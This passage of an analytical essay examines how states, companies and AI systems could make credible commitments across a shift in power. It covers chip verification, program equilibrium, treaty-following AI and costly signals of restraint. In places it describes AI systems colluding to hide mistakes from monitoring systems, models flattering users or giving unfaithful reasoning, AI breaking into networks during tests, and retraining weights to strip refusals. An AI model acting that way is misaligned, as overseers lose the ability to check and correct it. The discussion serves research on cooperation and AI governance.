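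Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing. Researchers have proposed having chips, or devices attached to them, keep a record of their calculations that the owner can't alter. An inspector could repeat a small sample of the calculations to check that a data centre had done what its owner declared, without taking the model away. This would be much like the sensor at the missile factory. This method might also avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, as long as the record didn't reveal how the model worked or where the data centre was vulnerable.

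In 2026 these methods are still far from ready for a treaty between rivals. The United States tracks chips mainly to enforce its export controls. In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia said it had built software that could help locate its chips, but customers could choose whether to install it. Under a treaty, the owner could be a government with physical control of the chips and experts who could take them apart. A device that works against smugglers might not withstand tampering by those experts.

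### Sharing models and benefits

A could also keep growing and give B a share of its gains. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, suggests that American and Chinese companies might develop AI together or exchange technology. He warns that sharing technology can make a rival better at attacking. He thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.

If A promises B a tenth of its AI profits every year, B has to trust A to keep paying once A is much stronger, which is the original commitment problem again. If A instead gives B the model itself, A can't take it back, so B loses less from the shift in power. But B also gets any dangerous abilities the model has. Canada took a similar risk when it supplied India with a reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

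One transfer wouldn't be enough either, because A would soon train a better model. A could agree to share every new model within six months, but if AI had made research ten times as fast, as in Ord's example, B would still be far behind. Sharing would therefore work better alongside a limit on how fast A could advance.

### Agreed caps on growth

A cap has to keep A's gain below the level at which B would attack, and it has to leave B time to respond if A breaks the agreement. It doesn't have to make the two sides equal, as the naval treaty shows. Leaving B enough time is much harder with AI than with battleships.

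Suppose countries A and B each own a million chips and agree to use only 100,000 of them for training. Training a dangerous system would then take 200 days. If A secretly used all its chips, it would need only 20 days, and inspectors who took a month to notice would be too late. If the agreement instead limited each country to 200,000 chips in total, A would need 100 days even if it used all of them for training. B would have much more time to detect the violation, but both countries would give up most of the chips they use for ordinary business.

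Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars. Governments could have made armies easier to limit by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost could easily have been too high. A tight limit on chips might be just as unattractive unless both governments thought the danger was very serious.

The United States and China would also argue about the ratio between their limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that governments pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, often in the same treaty, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 limits on missile defence. The United States, which has more advanced chips, might want to freeze the present balance, while China might insist on equal limits, and each could call its proposal fair.

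The parties may also disagree about who should comply first. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once an international authority and inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first. Neither would accept a period of relying on the other's promise. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by having both sides shut down chips in small, matched batches, since losing one batch would not leave either side defenceless.

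### Who could guarantee a deal between the strongest states

Britain could guarantee the settlement in Zimbabwe because it was stronger than either side. No third country is stronger than either the United States or China, and both can veto action by the UN Security Council. A coalition of smaller powers might try instead, but Walter warns that a guarantee by several countries is less credible, because any sign of hesitation weakens it.

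Smaller countries could still impose some penalties. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce many of the processors and memory chips that AI needs. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could threaten to cut off whichever side broke an agreement. In the earlier example, a penalty worth less than one year's prize was enough to prevent war.

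China would have good reason to doubt this threat, though, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security. China also has less to lose, because ASML already can't sell its best machines there. A threat to cut off chips would have little effect on a country whose AI had made it strong enough to do without foreign suppliers.

Other countries may be more useful as inspectors than as enforcers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies, which the inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to do. Fortna's findings give some reason for hope, because peacekeepers can help preserve peace even when they are much weaker than the armies they watch.

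The United States and China also have an advantage over rebels because neither would have to give up its armed forces to sign an AI agreement. Each could enforce the agreement itself as long as it could still seriously hurt the other. The limits would therefore have to stop both sides well before either could disarm the other, because the vulnerable side would then need an outside protector, as Walter's rebels do.

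Guarantees are easier to arrange within a country. A government could enforce a safety agreement between its own AI companies, or a company's promise to preserve an AI system after retiring it. No such authority has power over both AI systems and people, so an agreement between them might depend on whether AI systems could bind themselves in ways that states cannot.

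## Whether AI systems could bind themselves in ways that states cannot

In 1914 no Russian promise could have settled what Russia would do in 1917, because that decision would belong to whoever governed Russia that year. A computer program's behavior, by contrast, depends on its code, which another party could in principle read before deciding whether to trust the program. If the code implements a promise, that promise will still hold after the program becomes stronger, unless someone changes the code.

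### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers games in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other before choosing a move. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma between AI and people, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If they play once without submitting programs, both attack.

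Now suppose both sides submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The two texts match, so each side gets 3,000. If one side submits anything else, the texts differ, the other side's program attacks, and the side that switched gets at most 1,000. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It needs no court, no outside guarantor and no second round. (Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it.)

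Promises that depend on each other can be impossible to keep at the same time. If two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, avoid this by having each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. They prove that in two-player games such commitments can produce any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Either side can also choose not to commit.

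Those outcomes include the results of lotteries that neither side can rig. In one of their games, each side gets 2 if both fight. If one fights and the other gives way, the one that fights gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Drawing lots to decide who gives way gives each side 5 on average. Powell doubted that the loser of such a draw would accept the result, but here both sides commit to the result before the draw.

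### Cooperating without identical code

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares texts. If two programmers wrote the same idea in slightly different code, their programs would attack each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

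Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they search for a proof for long enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of this existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

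Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but each step has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so it lasts 20 steps on average. The drawback is that an opponent that always attacks gets 1,200 on average instead of 1,000, though this is still much less than the 3,000 it would get by cooperating.

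| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against one that never attacks | Against one that always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Attacks |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Attacks | Attacks |
| Oesterheld's | Cooperates | Cooperates | Attacks 95% of the time |

Barasz and colleagues think FairBot wastes an opportunity by cooperating with programs that would never retaliate, so their second design, PrudentBot, exploits such programs. A system that promised peace unconditionally could therefore do badly against a well-designed opponent.

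Simulation may suit real AI systems better than proof, because proving anything about how a large neural network will behave could be impossible. But simulation gets harder with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that each program in a three-player game has to simulate two others, which each simulate two more, and the process may never end. They show that simulation can achieve everything Tennenholtz's method can if the programs share a source of random numbers, but not otherwise.

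### A promise that survives the power shift

In the earlier example, A's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 per cent next year. B attacks because fighting now is worth 5.6 to it, while A's best credible offer is worth only 4.96. But both would do better if B received 60 per cent of the prize every year.

Suppose A is an AI system that writes B's 60 per cent share into its own code today, in a form that nobody can change, and lets B read it. Peace is now worth 6 to B, so B has no reason to attack, even though A will still grow just as strong. A gets 4, compared with 2.4 from war. Any fixed share for B between 56 and 76 per cent would leave both better off than fighting.

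B can reasonably accept a promise without being certain that A will keep it. Suppose a broken promise would leave B with its agreed share this year and afterwards only what A can't take by force. B should then accept a 60 per cent share if it is at least 72 per cent sure that A will keep the promise. If A offers 70 per cent, B needs to be only 40 per cent sure. That threshold rises to 78 per cent if a broken promise would leave B with nothing from next year. A can therefore make up for weak proof with a better offer, although a better offer also gives A more to gain by breaking its promise.

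For B to have that confidence, it needs reason to believe four things:

- The code it read is the code that A runs.
- A has no hidden copies or other systems that could act without the promise.
- The promise also binds A's later versions.
- It binds the people who own A or can alter it.

The first is difficult. Secure hardware might show that A is running the model B examined, but a modern model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the model will keep a promise. B could test a copy, but the copy might recognise the test and behave differently. A would also have to give B its most valuable technology.

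A short program would be much easier to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write Python programs that analyse and respond to one another. Other parties can check what such a program will do without understanding the model that wrote it. A and B might therefore do better to put a simple program in charge of B's payments than to verify all of A's aims. But the program can only control what A has connected to it, and A might be able to seize the payments by force.

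Hidden copies matter less if the system that made the promise controls most of A's factories and weapons, because a copy in a secret data centre would have little to fight with. Later versions are a bigger problem, since developers replace their models often.

The last condition would prevent A's owners from retraining it to correct a dangerous flaw, which people have good reason to want them to be able to do. But if the owners can retrain A, B has to trust them, and the original commitment problem returns.

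In a bargain between AI and people, readable code could also help only the AI system make a credible promise. People could read its code to judge whether it would leave them their share after it becomes stronger, but they have no code that the system could read to judge whether they would keep a promise not to delete it.

### Merging two sets of aims

Two AI systems might avoid some of these problems by jointly building a successor that replaces them both. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, call this a "value handshake". The successor's goal would be to carry out their agreement, which in the example might give B's aims a weight of 60 per cent and A's 40. If A and B then handed everything they controlled to the successor, neither could later grow stronger and reopen the deal.

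The handover is the dangerous part because each system, like Walter's rebels, would have to give up its means of defence, and one that secretly kept a copy of itself could then attack the other. Each would also have to check that the other hadn't built a back door into the successor. If Salib is right that AI systems will find it hard to align their successors, A and B may not know how to build one that pursues either set of aims, let alone a mixture. A merger seems plausible only for systems that understand their own workings far better than today's do. It could also be bad for people, since the two systems could divide everything between themselves.

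### AI that refuses to break a treaty

States could take a less ambitious approach, using AI systems that can already read ordinary legal language. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse illegal orders. They are especially worried about governments staffed by "AI henchmen", which would carry out orders that many human officials would refuse.

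*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agreements between states. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions its task might violate, interpret them, consult an arbitration body's rulings if the text was unclear, and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could make a promise to share the benefits of AI almost irrevocable, which would address a weaker state's fear that the leading state will withdraw the promise as its advantage grows.

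Suppose A's agents run its banks and data centres, and a treaty entitles B to a tenth of A's AI profits. If A's leaders ordered the agents to stop paying, the agents would refuse. The leaders could replace them with agents that would obey, but this would take time and B might notice. The treaty would work a little like the Washington naval limits, under which each side expected to learn of a violation early enough to respond.

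Treaties are much vaguer than Tennenholtz's one-line program, so each side's agents might interpret a treaty in that side's favour. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that common training methods encourage models to tell users what they want to hear, and that a model's stated reasoning may not be its real reasoning. In one experiment they describe, models correctly explained how to identify customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. A team of agents might also split a violation into steps that each look lawful.

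A further difficulty is that AI models get replaced. A treaty could require agents that work on AI research to make every later model follow the treaty too, but Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that this might mean giving the agents more access and authority than governments would accept, and that it would be dangerous if the agents' aims were wrong.

A state that obeyed a treaty perfectly could still leave it lawfully. Japan announced its departure from the naval treaty in 1934, and an AI agent that followed the treaty would have had no grounds to object. An agreement meant to survive a power shift would need to make withdrawal slow or impossible, which governments rarely accept.

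### Why capable systems might still fight

Clifton and colleagues ask whether very capable AI systems would avoid wars that both sides would regret. Fearon attributes war mainly to private information and the inability to commit, and AI systems could remove both causes if they could disclose information and bind themselves. In 1904 Japan couldn't prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plan of attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, show how computer agents could avoid this problem by revealing a secret only to an opponent that has committed to using it in a particular way. Japan could have shown Russia the plan if Russia had been able to commit to using it only to negotiate.

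Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems might not be able to bind themselves. Redesigning themselves to be readable could take time that they can't spare in a race. They might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build readable successors. And some systems may be too complex for anyone to verify, however advanced the technology. The second reason seems the most worrying for the near future, because AI systems have already broken into companies' networks during tests, and nobody can yet confirm a large model's aims by inspecting it.

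Better commitments would also leave some causes of war in place. In the example, B's share could be anything from 56 to 76 per cent. Suppose A commits to giving no more than 60 per cent and B, at the same time, commits to accepting no less than 70. The two demands cause a war even though each is reasonable by itself. Clifton and colleagues suggest that systems could reduce this danger by also committing to a fallback procedure for incompatible demands. Both would have to adopt it before making their demands.

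Some AI systems might be more willing to fight than others. If developers reward systems for outperforming rivals, the systems may learn to accept losses in order to inflict larger ones. A system that is spiteful in this way counts its opponent's losses as a partial benefit, so there are fewer peaceful deals that it prefers to fighting.

### Promises and threats

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced system might change its own goals, and let others observe the change, to bargain better. Such a change could help it cooperate, blackmail others or resist blackmail.

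Suppose A can launch an attack in which B would lose 50 and A would lose 5, and A demands 20 to hold off. B would normally refuse, because A would gain nothing by attacking afterwards. But if B can see that A's code will launch the attack automatically unless B pays, B is better off paying. If B had already committed itself never to pay, and A could see that, A would have no reason to make the threat. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit without reading the other's code, the attack goes ahead and both lose.

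Clifton and colleagues accept that making commitments somewhat more credible could increase the total damage from conflict, because it would encourage more threats. One proposed remedy is to give an AI system a "surrogate goal", so that it responds to the threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its owners value. A blackmailer could then demand the same payment by threatening the harmless act, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

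Program equilibrium doesn't favour fair agreements either. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which each side gets 3,000, but also one in which one side gets about 4,333 and the other 1,000. A system that commits first, or bargains better, could secure the unequal one.

Cooperation between two AI systems may harm other parties. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) find that agents with partial knowledge of each other's programs cooperate more as they learn more about those programs. The researchers regard this as a danger, because developers often use one AI system to check another, and two systems that can trust each other could agree to hide their mistakes. Developers could limit what the systems know about each other, but this would also make it harder for rival systems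 to reach a peace that both could trust.

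## Whether an agreement can bind an actor that becomes overwhelmingly powerful

Suppose A promises in a treaty to leave B alone, and then builds a superintelligence that gives it a decisive strategic advantage. B can no longer punish A for anything. A sceptic would say that the treaty is now worthless, and that B should have foreseen this before signing. The argument has three premises:

1. An actor keeps an agreement only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.
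2. Those losses come from what other actors would do in response.
3. An overwhelmingly powerful actor has nothing to fear from other actors.

If all three hold, no agreement can bind such an actor.

Each premise has exceptions. An actor may keep an agreement because it has made itself unable to break it, or because it never wanted to dominate anyone and so needs almost no deterrent. A government that tries to violate a treaty might also meet resistance from its own voters, judges, soldiers or AI agents. And a country that could defeat the other party to an agreement might be unable to defeat everyone else at once, or to stay ahead for long.

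Still, an actor with a decisive strategic advantage has, almost by definition, nothing to fear from its rivals. The sceptic's case is therefore strongest if B is certain that A will gain such an advantage.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelming power to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which they call the power-shift problem, is that any measure meant to reassure rivals must still work if the United States becomes far stronger. A penalty that would hurt today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The other, the type-shift problem, is that even if American leaders have no wish to dominate anyone now, voters may replace them, or they may change their minds once domination becomes possible.

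A cheap promise does little about either problem, because an aggressive government would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore consider four kinds of signal that cost something:

| Signal | When A pays | Does it make dominating B less attractive? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if A breaks its promise | Yes |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever A does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever A does | No |
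| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by keeping its promise | Yes |

Suppose each side would lose 20 from a war now. If B doesn't attack, an aggressive A would later gain 60 by dominating B, while a restrained A would gain nothing. A could try to prove its restraint with a sunk cost, such as an expensive gift to the rest of the world. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and keep its chance to gain 60. An aggressive A would therefore make any gift that a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from the gift.

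Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fail for the same reason. Both kinds of cost can show that a country is willing to fight, since a country that doesn't care much about a dispute won't pay to mobilise its army. They don't show that a government will restrain itself, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does.

A could bind itself by publicly staking its reputation on the promise. For this to work in the example, breaking the promise would have to leave A at least 60 worse off. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries might want to punish the United States but be too weak. Breaking the promise would probably still have some drawback, because a country that could outgrow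 its rivals peacefully might not want to rule them as a tyrant. An aggressive government is assumed to mind being a tyrant less.

### A deposit held by someone else

A reducible cost seems more promising. A could put valuable assets in escrow with a third party, C, which would keep or destroy them if A broke its promise. In the example, an aggressive A would gain 60 by breaking its promise. A deposit worth 40 is therefore too small, but one worth 70 would make breaking the promise a loss of 10.

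That assumes A can't simply take the deposit back. The stronger A becomes, the larger the deposit has to be:

| A's chance of recovering the deposit by force | Smallest deposit that deters A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
| 25% | 80 |
| 50% | 120 |
| 90% | 600 |
| 100% | No deposit is enough |

The bottom row shows the sceptic's case. Patell and Guest point out that C could destroy the deposit as soon as it saw A attack B, so A would have to overpower B and C at once. This threat helps restrain A if A's advantage is large but incomplete.

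The deposit also has to keep its value. If AI makes A ten times richer, a sum that was once worth 70 to it might be worth only 7. A could add to the deposit as its economy grew. Patell and Guest also suggest using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though it is hard to imagine a government giving up world domination to avoid losing them.

If C returned the deposit on a fixed date, A could also behave well until then and attack the next day. To avoid this, A could keep many of its AI chips in C's territory and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while C could seize or destroy them at any time. This is the most practical version of the idea, because A could still use the chips it had put under C's control. But C would have to be a country that A trusted and couldn't easily coerce, and A would have to keep replacing old chips with new ones.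 C might also use its control of the chips to make demands of its own.

### Removing the ability to break the promise

A foreclosure guarantee is a step taken now that makes a later abuse of power very difficult or impossible. Unlike a deposit, it doesn't need to outweigh what A would gain from that abuse. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that have them but refuse to use them for that purpose.

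Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter. Including it in specifications would be a modest signal of good intentions, but far from a guarantee. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The developer has a copy, and the government could probably get one.

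Limits built into chips might be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed hardware that would enforce rules about what AI systems can do, but it may take several years to develop. Even an AI that couldn't design weapons might make discoveries that people could use to design them. Keeping AI out of all such research would prevent this, but would also mean losing many of AI's benefits.

Other guarantees would apply to weapons. An "active shield", which Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. B would need to know that A could not remove this restriction, that A had few unrestricted weapons, and that nobody could fool the sensors that detect attacks. A might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and B might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

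A simpler rule would be easier to enforce. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that switches itself off if it enters the rival's airspace, which requires it only to track its own position. But such a missile also couldn't retaliate against targets inside the rival's territory, so the rule seems better suited to interceptors and other defensive weapons.

Automatic degradation would punish A for attacking rather than prevent the attack. For example, a device might cut the power to A's military data centres if it detected a first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This is evidence that governments can agree on automatic penalties, but the penalty applied to Iran, the weaker party, and nothing comparable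 happened to the United States when it withdrew in 2018. A device that could cripple A would also be dangerous if it went off by mistake or if B learned how to trigger it.

All these guarantees are hard to verify, for much the same reasons as a promise written into an AI system's code. Even if A let B inspect its known systems, B would still have to rule out secret ones.

Successor systems are also a problem, as they are for treaty-following AI, because each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that the same technique could make badly chosen principles permanent. The guarantee would also have to withstand attempts by A's other AI systems to remove it. Foreclosure is an exception to the sceptic's argument, but nobody yet knows how to build a guarantee that would reassure a suspicious rival.

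### The English crown after 1688

Some very powerful actors have accepted limits that lasted. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast argue that England's political settlement after 1688 made the crown's promises credible for the first time. Earlier kings had often cheated their lenders. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for a year, but the lenders didn't get their money back until 1628. Earlier kings had also dismissed judges who ruled against them.

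After 1688 the crown needed Parliament's consent for new taxes and for changes to the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders had begun to trust the government. They are probably right, although interest rates did not fall immediately, and borrowing rose partly because the government was fighting an expensive war with France.

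The settlement held partly because it benefited the king. Parliament gave William III enough revenue to fight his war, and he could not easily have raised that money by force. But North and Weingast also stress that Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king. Its supporters had overthrown Charles I, and James II had lost his throne in 1688. Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, similarly attributes the government's new credibility to a changed balance of power between Parliament and the crown.

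The crown was therefore not overwhelmingly strong. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. James II did have one, but William arrived with a Dutch army and many of James's officers deserted. An army of obedient AI systems would not desert its ruler. The English case shows how a written agreement can bind a powerful actor that others can still remove, which is consistent with the sceptic's view.

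American institutions could provide a similar check if the country's leaders were tempted to use a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes. A 2014 bill that never became law defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack carried out by AI, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon.

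### The United States after 1945

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studies countries that gain a "windfall" of power by winning a major war. The winner can dominate the other countries, abandon them, or create institutions that limit its own power in return for their lasting cooperation. He argues that the United States chose institutions after 1945, when it helped create the United Nations, NATO and new bodies to manage the world economy. Its allies could follow its open political debates and try to influence them, so they had less reason to fear that it would dominate or abandon them.

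The United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage after World War II, although Ikenberry says that no country had ever emerged so dominant from so large a war. Even with its atomic monopoly, it could not count on defeating the Soviet Union, and it wanted allies to help contain Soviet power. Ikenberry also acknowledges that the United States tried to bind others while staying as free as possible itself, and that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the institutions contributed.

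He therefore puts more weight on what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States led its nearest rival by a larger margin than any leading country had in three centuries, yet its alliances survived and its allies did not join forces against it. This is a better test, but it does not test overwhelming power, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons. The United States also had little to gain by attacking its allies. When it did want to use force, the institutions restrained it less, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation.

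Ikenberry's explanation may also apply less well to a country with superintelligence. Institutions appeal to the winner partly because they can preserve a favourable order after its military advantage has faded. A country that expected its advantage to last for ever would have less reason to accept the limits that institutions impose.

### A company with a trillion-dollar profit

An AI company could also become too powerful to be held to its promises. Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they intend to benefit humanity, but each has considerable freedom to decide what that means. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose a more definite commitment in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign a contract to give away a share of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of world output. That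 threshold is now above $1 trillion a year.

Signing the clause has a low expected cost for any particular company, because it will probably never owe much. By the same reasoning, rival countries could find it easier to agree on limits before they know who will win the AI race, but those limits would be no easier to enforce.

O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a company with such profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. It might find loopholes, defeat every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients shares in the company and access to any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in court. They accept that these measures can't fully remove the danger.

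A company might be able to escape the Windfall Clause without corrupting the courts. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the usual way of calculating damages in English law could make the clause practically unenforceable, and *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines when a developer would profit by breaking it and paying the damages. If a company owed $300 billion but expected a court to award only $50 billion, it would expect to save $250 billion by breaking the contract.

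Companies can also change their promises before keeping them becomes inconvenient. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, but eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that its 2025 reorganisation removed the cap. OpenAI had not yet made enough profit for the cap to matter. The public did not lose everything, though. Taylor (2025) reports in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit stayed in control and held shares worth about $130 billion.

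Shares are probably a better safeguard than a promise about future profits, because the new owner has them before the company becomes more powerful. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Once the fund owned the shares, Anthropic could not simply decide to keep them. But ownership is a legal right, so the fund would still depend on a government strong enough to protect it from the company.

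### When the rival is uncertain

B can hold back from attacking without being sure that A will keep its word, as with a promise written into code. Suppose B would lose 20 in a war now and 80 if A dominated it. In Patell and Guest's model, B holds back if it puts the chance of domination at 25 per cent or less (20 divided by 80).

If B is certain that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage, A has to convince B that A is at least 75 per cent likely not to abuse it. This standard is hard to meet because B has to allow for changes in A's leaders and their aims. Patell and Guest think the United States might meet it only with a great deal of policy work and several technical breakthroughs.

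In reality B would probably be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, and whether A was close to getting it. A then has much less to prove:

| B's estimate of the chance that A will gain the advantage | Highest chance of abuse that B will accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | Any |

Measures too weak to bind A could therefore still prevent a war. If B thinks A has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the advantage and a 60 per cent chance of abusing it, B attacks. To prevent this, A needs only to lower B's estimate of the chance of abuse to 50 per cent. Regular talks, leaders with a record of restraint and some control by Congress might together be enough, even though none of them would stop a determined president. Mazarr suggests that the United States could also show restraint in using new AI capabilities as they arrive. B might reasonably doubt that this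 restraint would continue once A was much stronger, but it would be better evidence of A's intentions than a speech.

The promise might not have to last forever either. If B expected to catch up within five years, it would need reassurance only until then.

Attempts to reassure B could backfire by making it more worried about what A is building. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might make such weapons seem close. Suppose the rules lower B's estimate of the chance of abuse from 60 to 45 per cent, but raise its estimate of the chance that A will gain the advantage from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. B's estimate of the overall danger rises from 30 to 31.5 per cent, and B still attacks.

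A's promises would also have to cover its companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power. They might give little weight to a government pledge that did not bind American companies.

Partial reassurance works best against the kinds of attack that would harm the attacker most. If secret sabotage were sure to stop A's project and B would lose only 2 by carrying it out, B would hold back only if it thought the chance of A dominating it was 2.5 per cent or less. A might therefore persuade B not to start a war and still have to guard its data centres against B's hackers.
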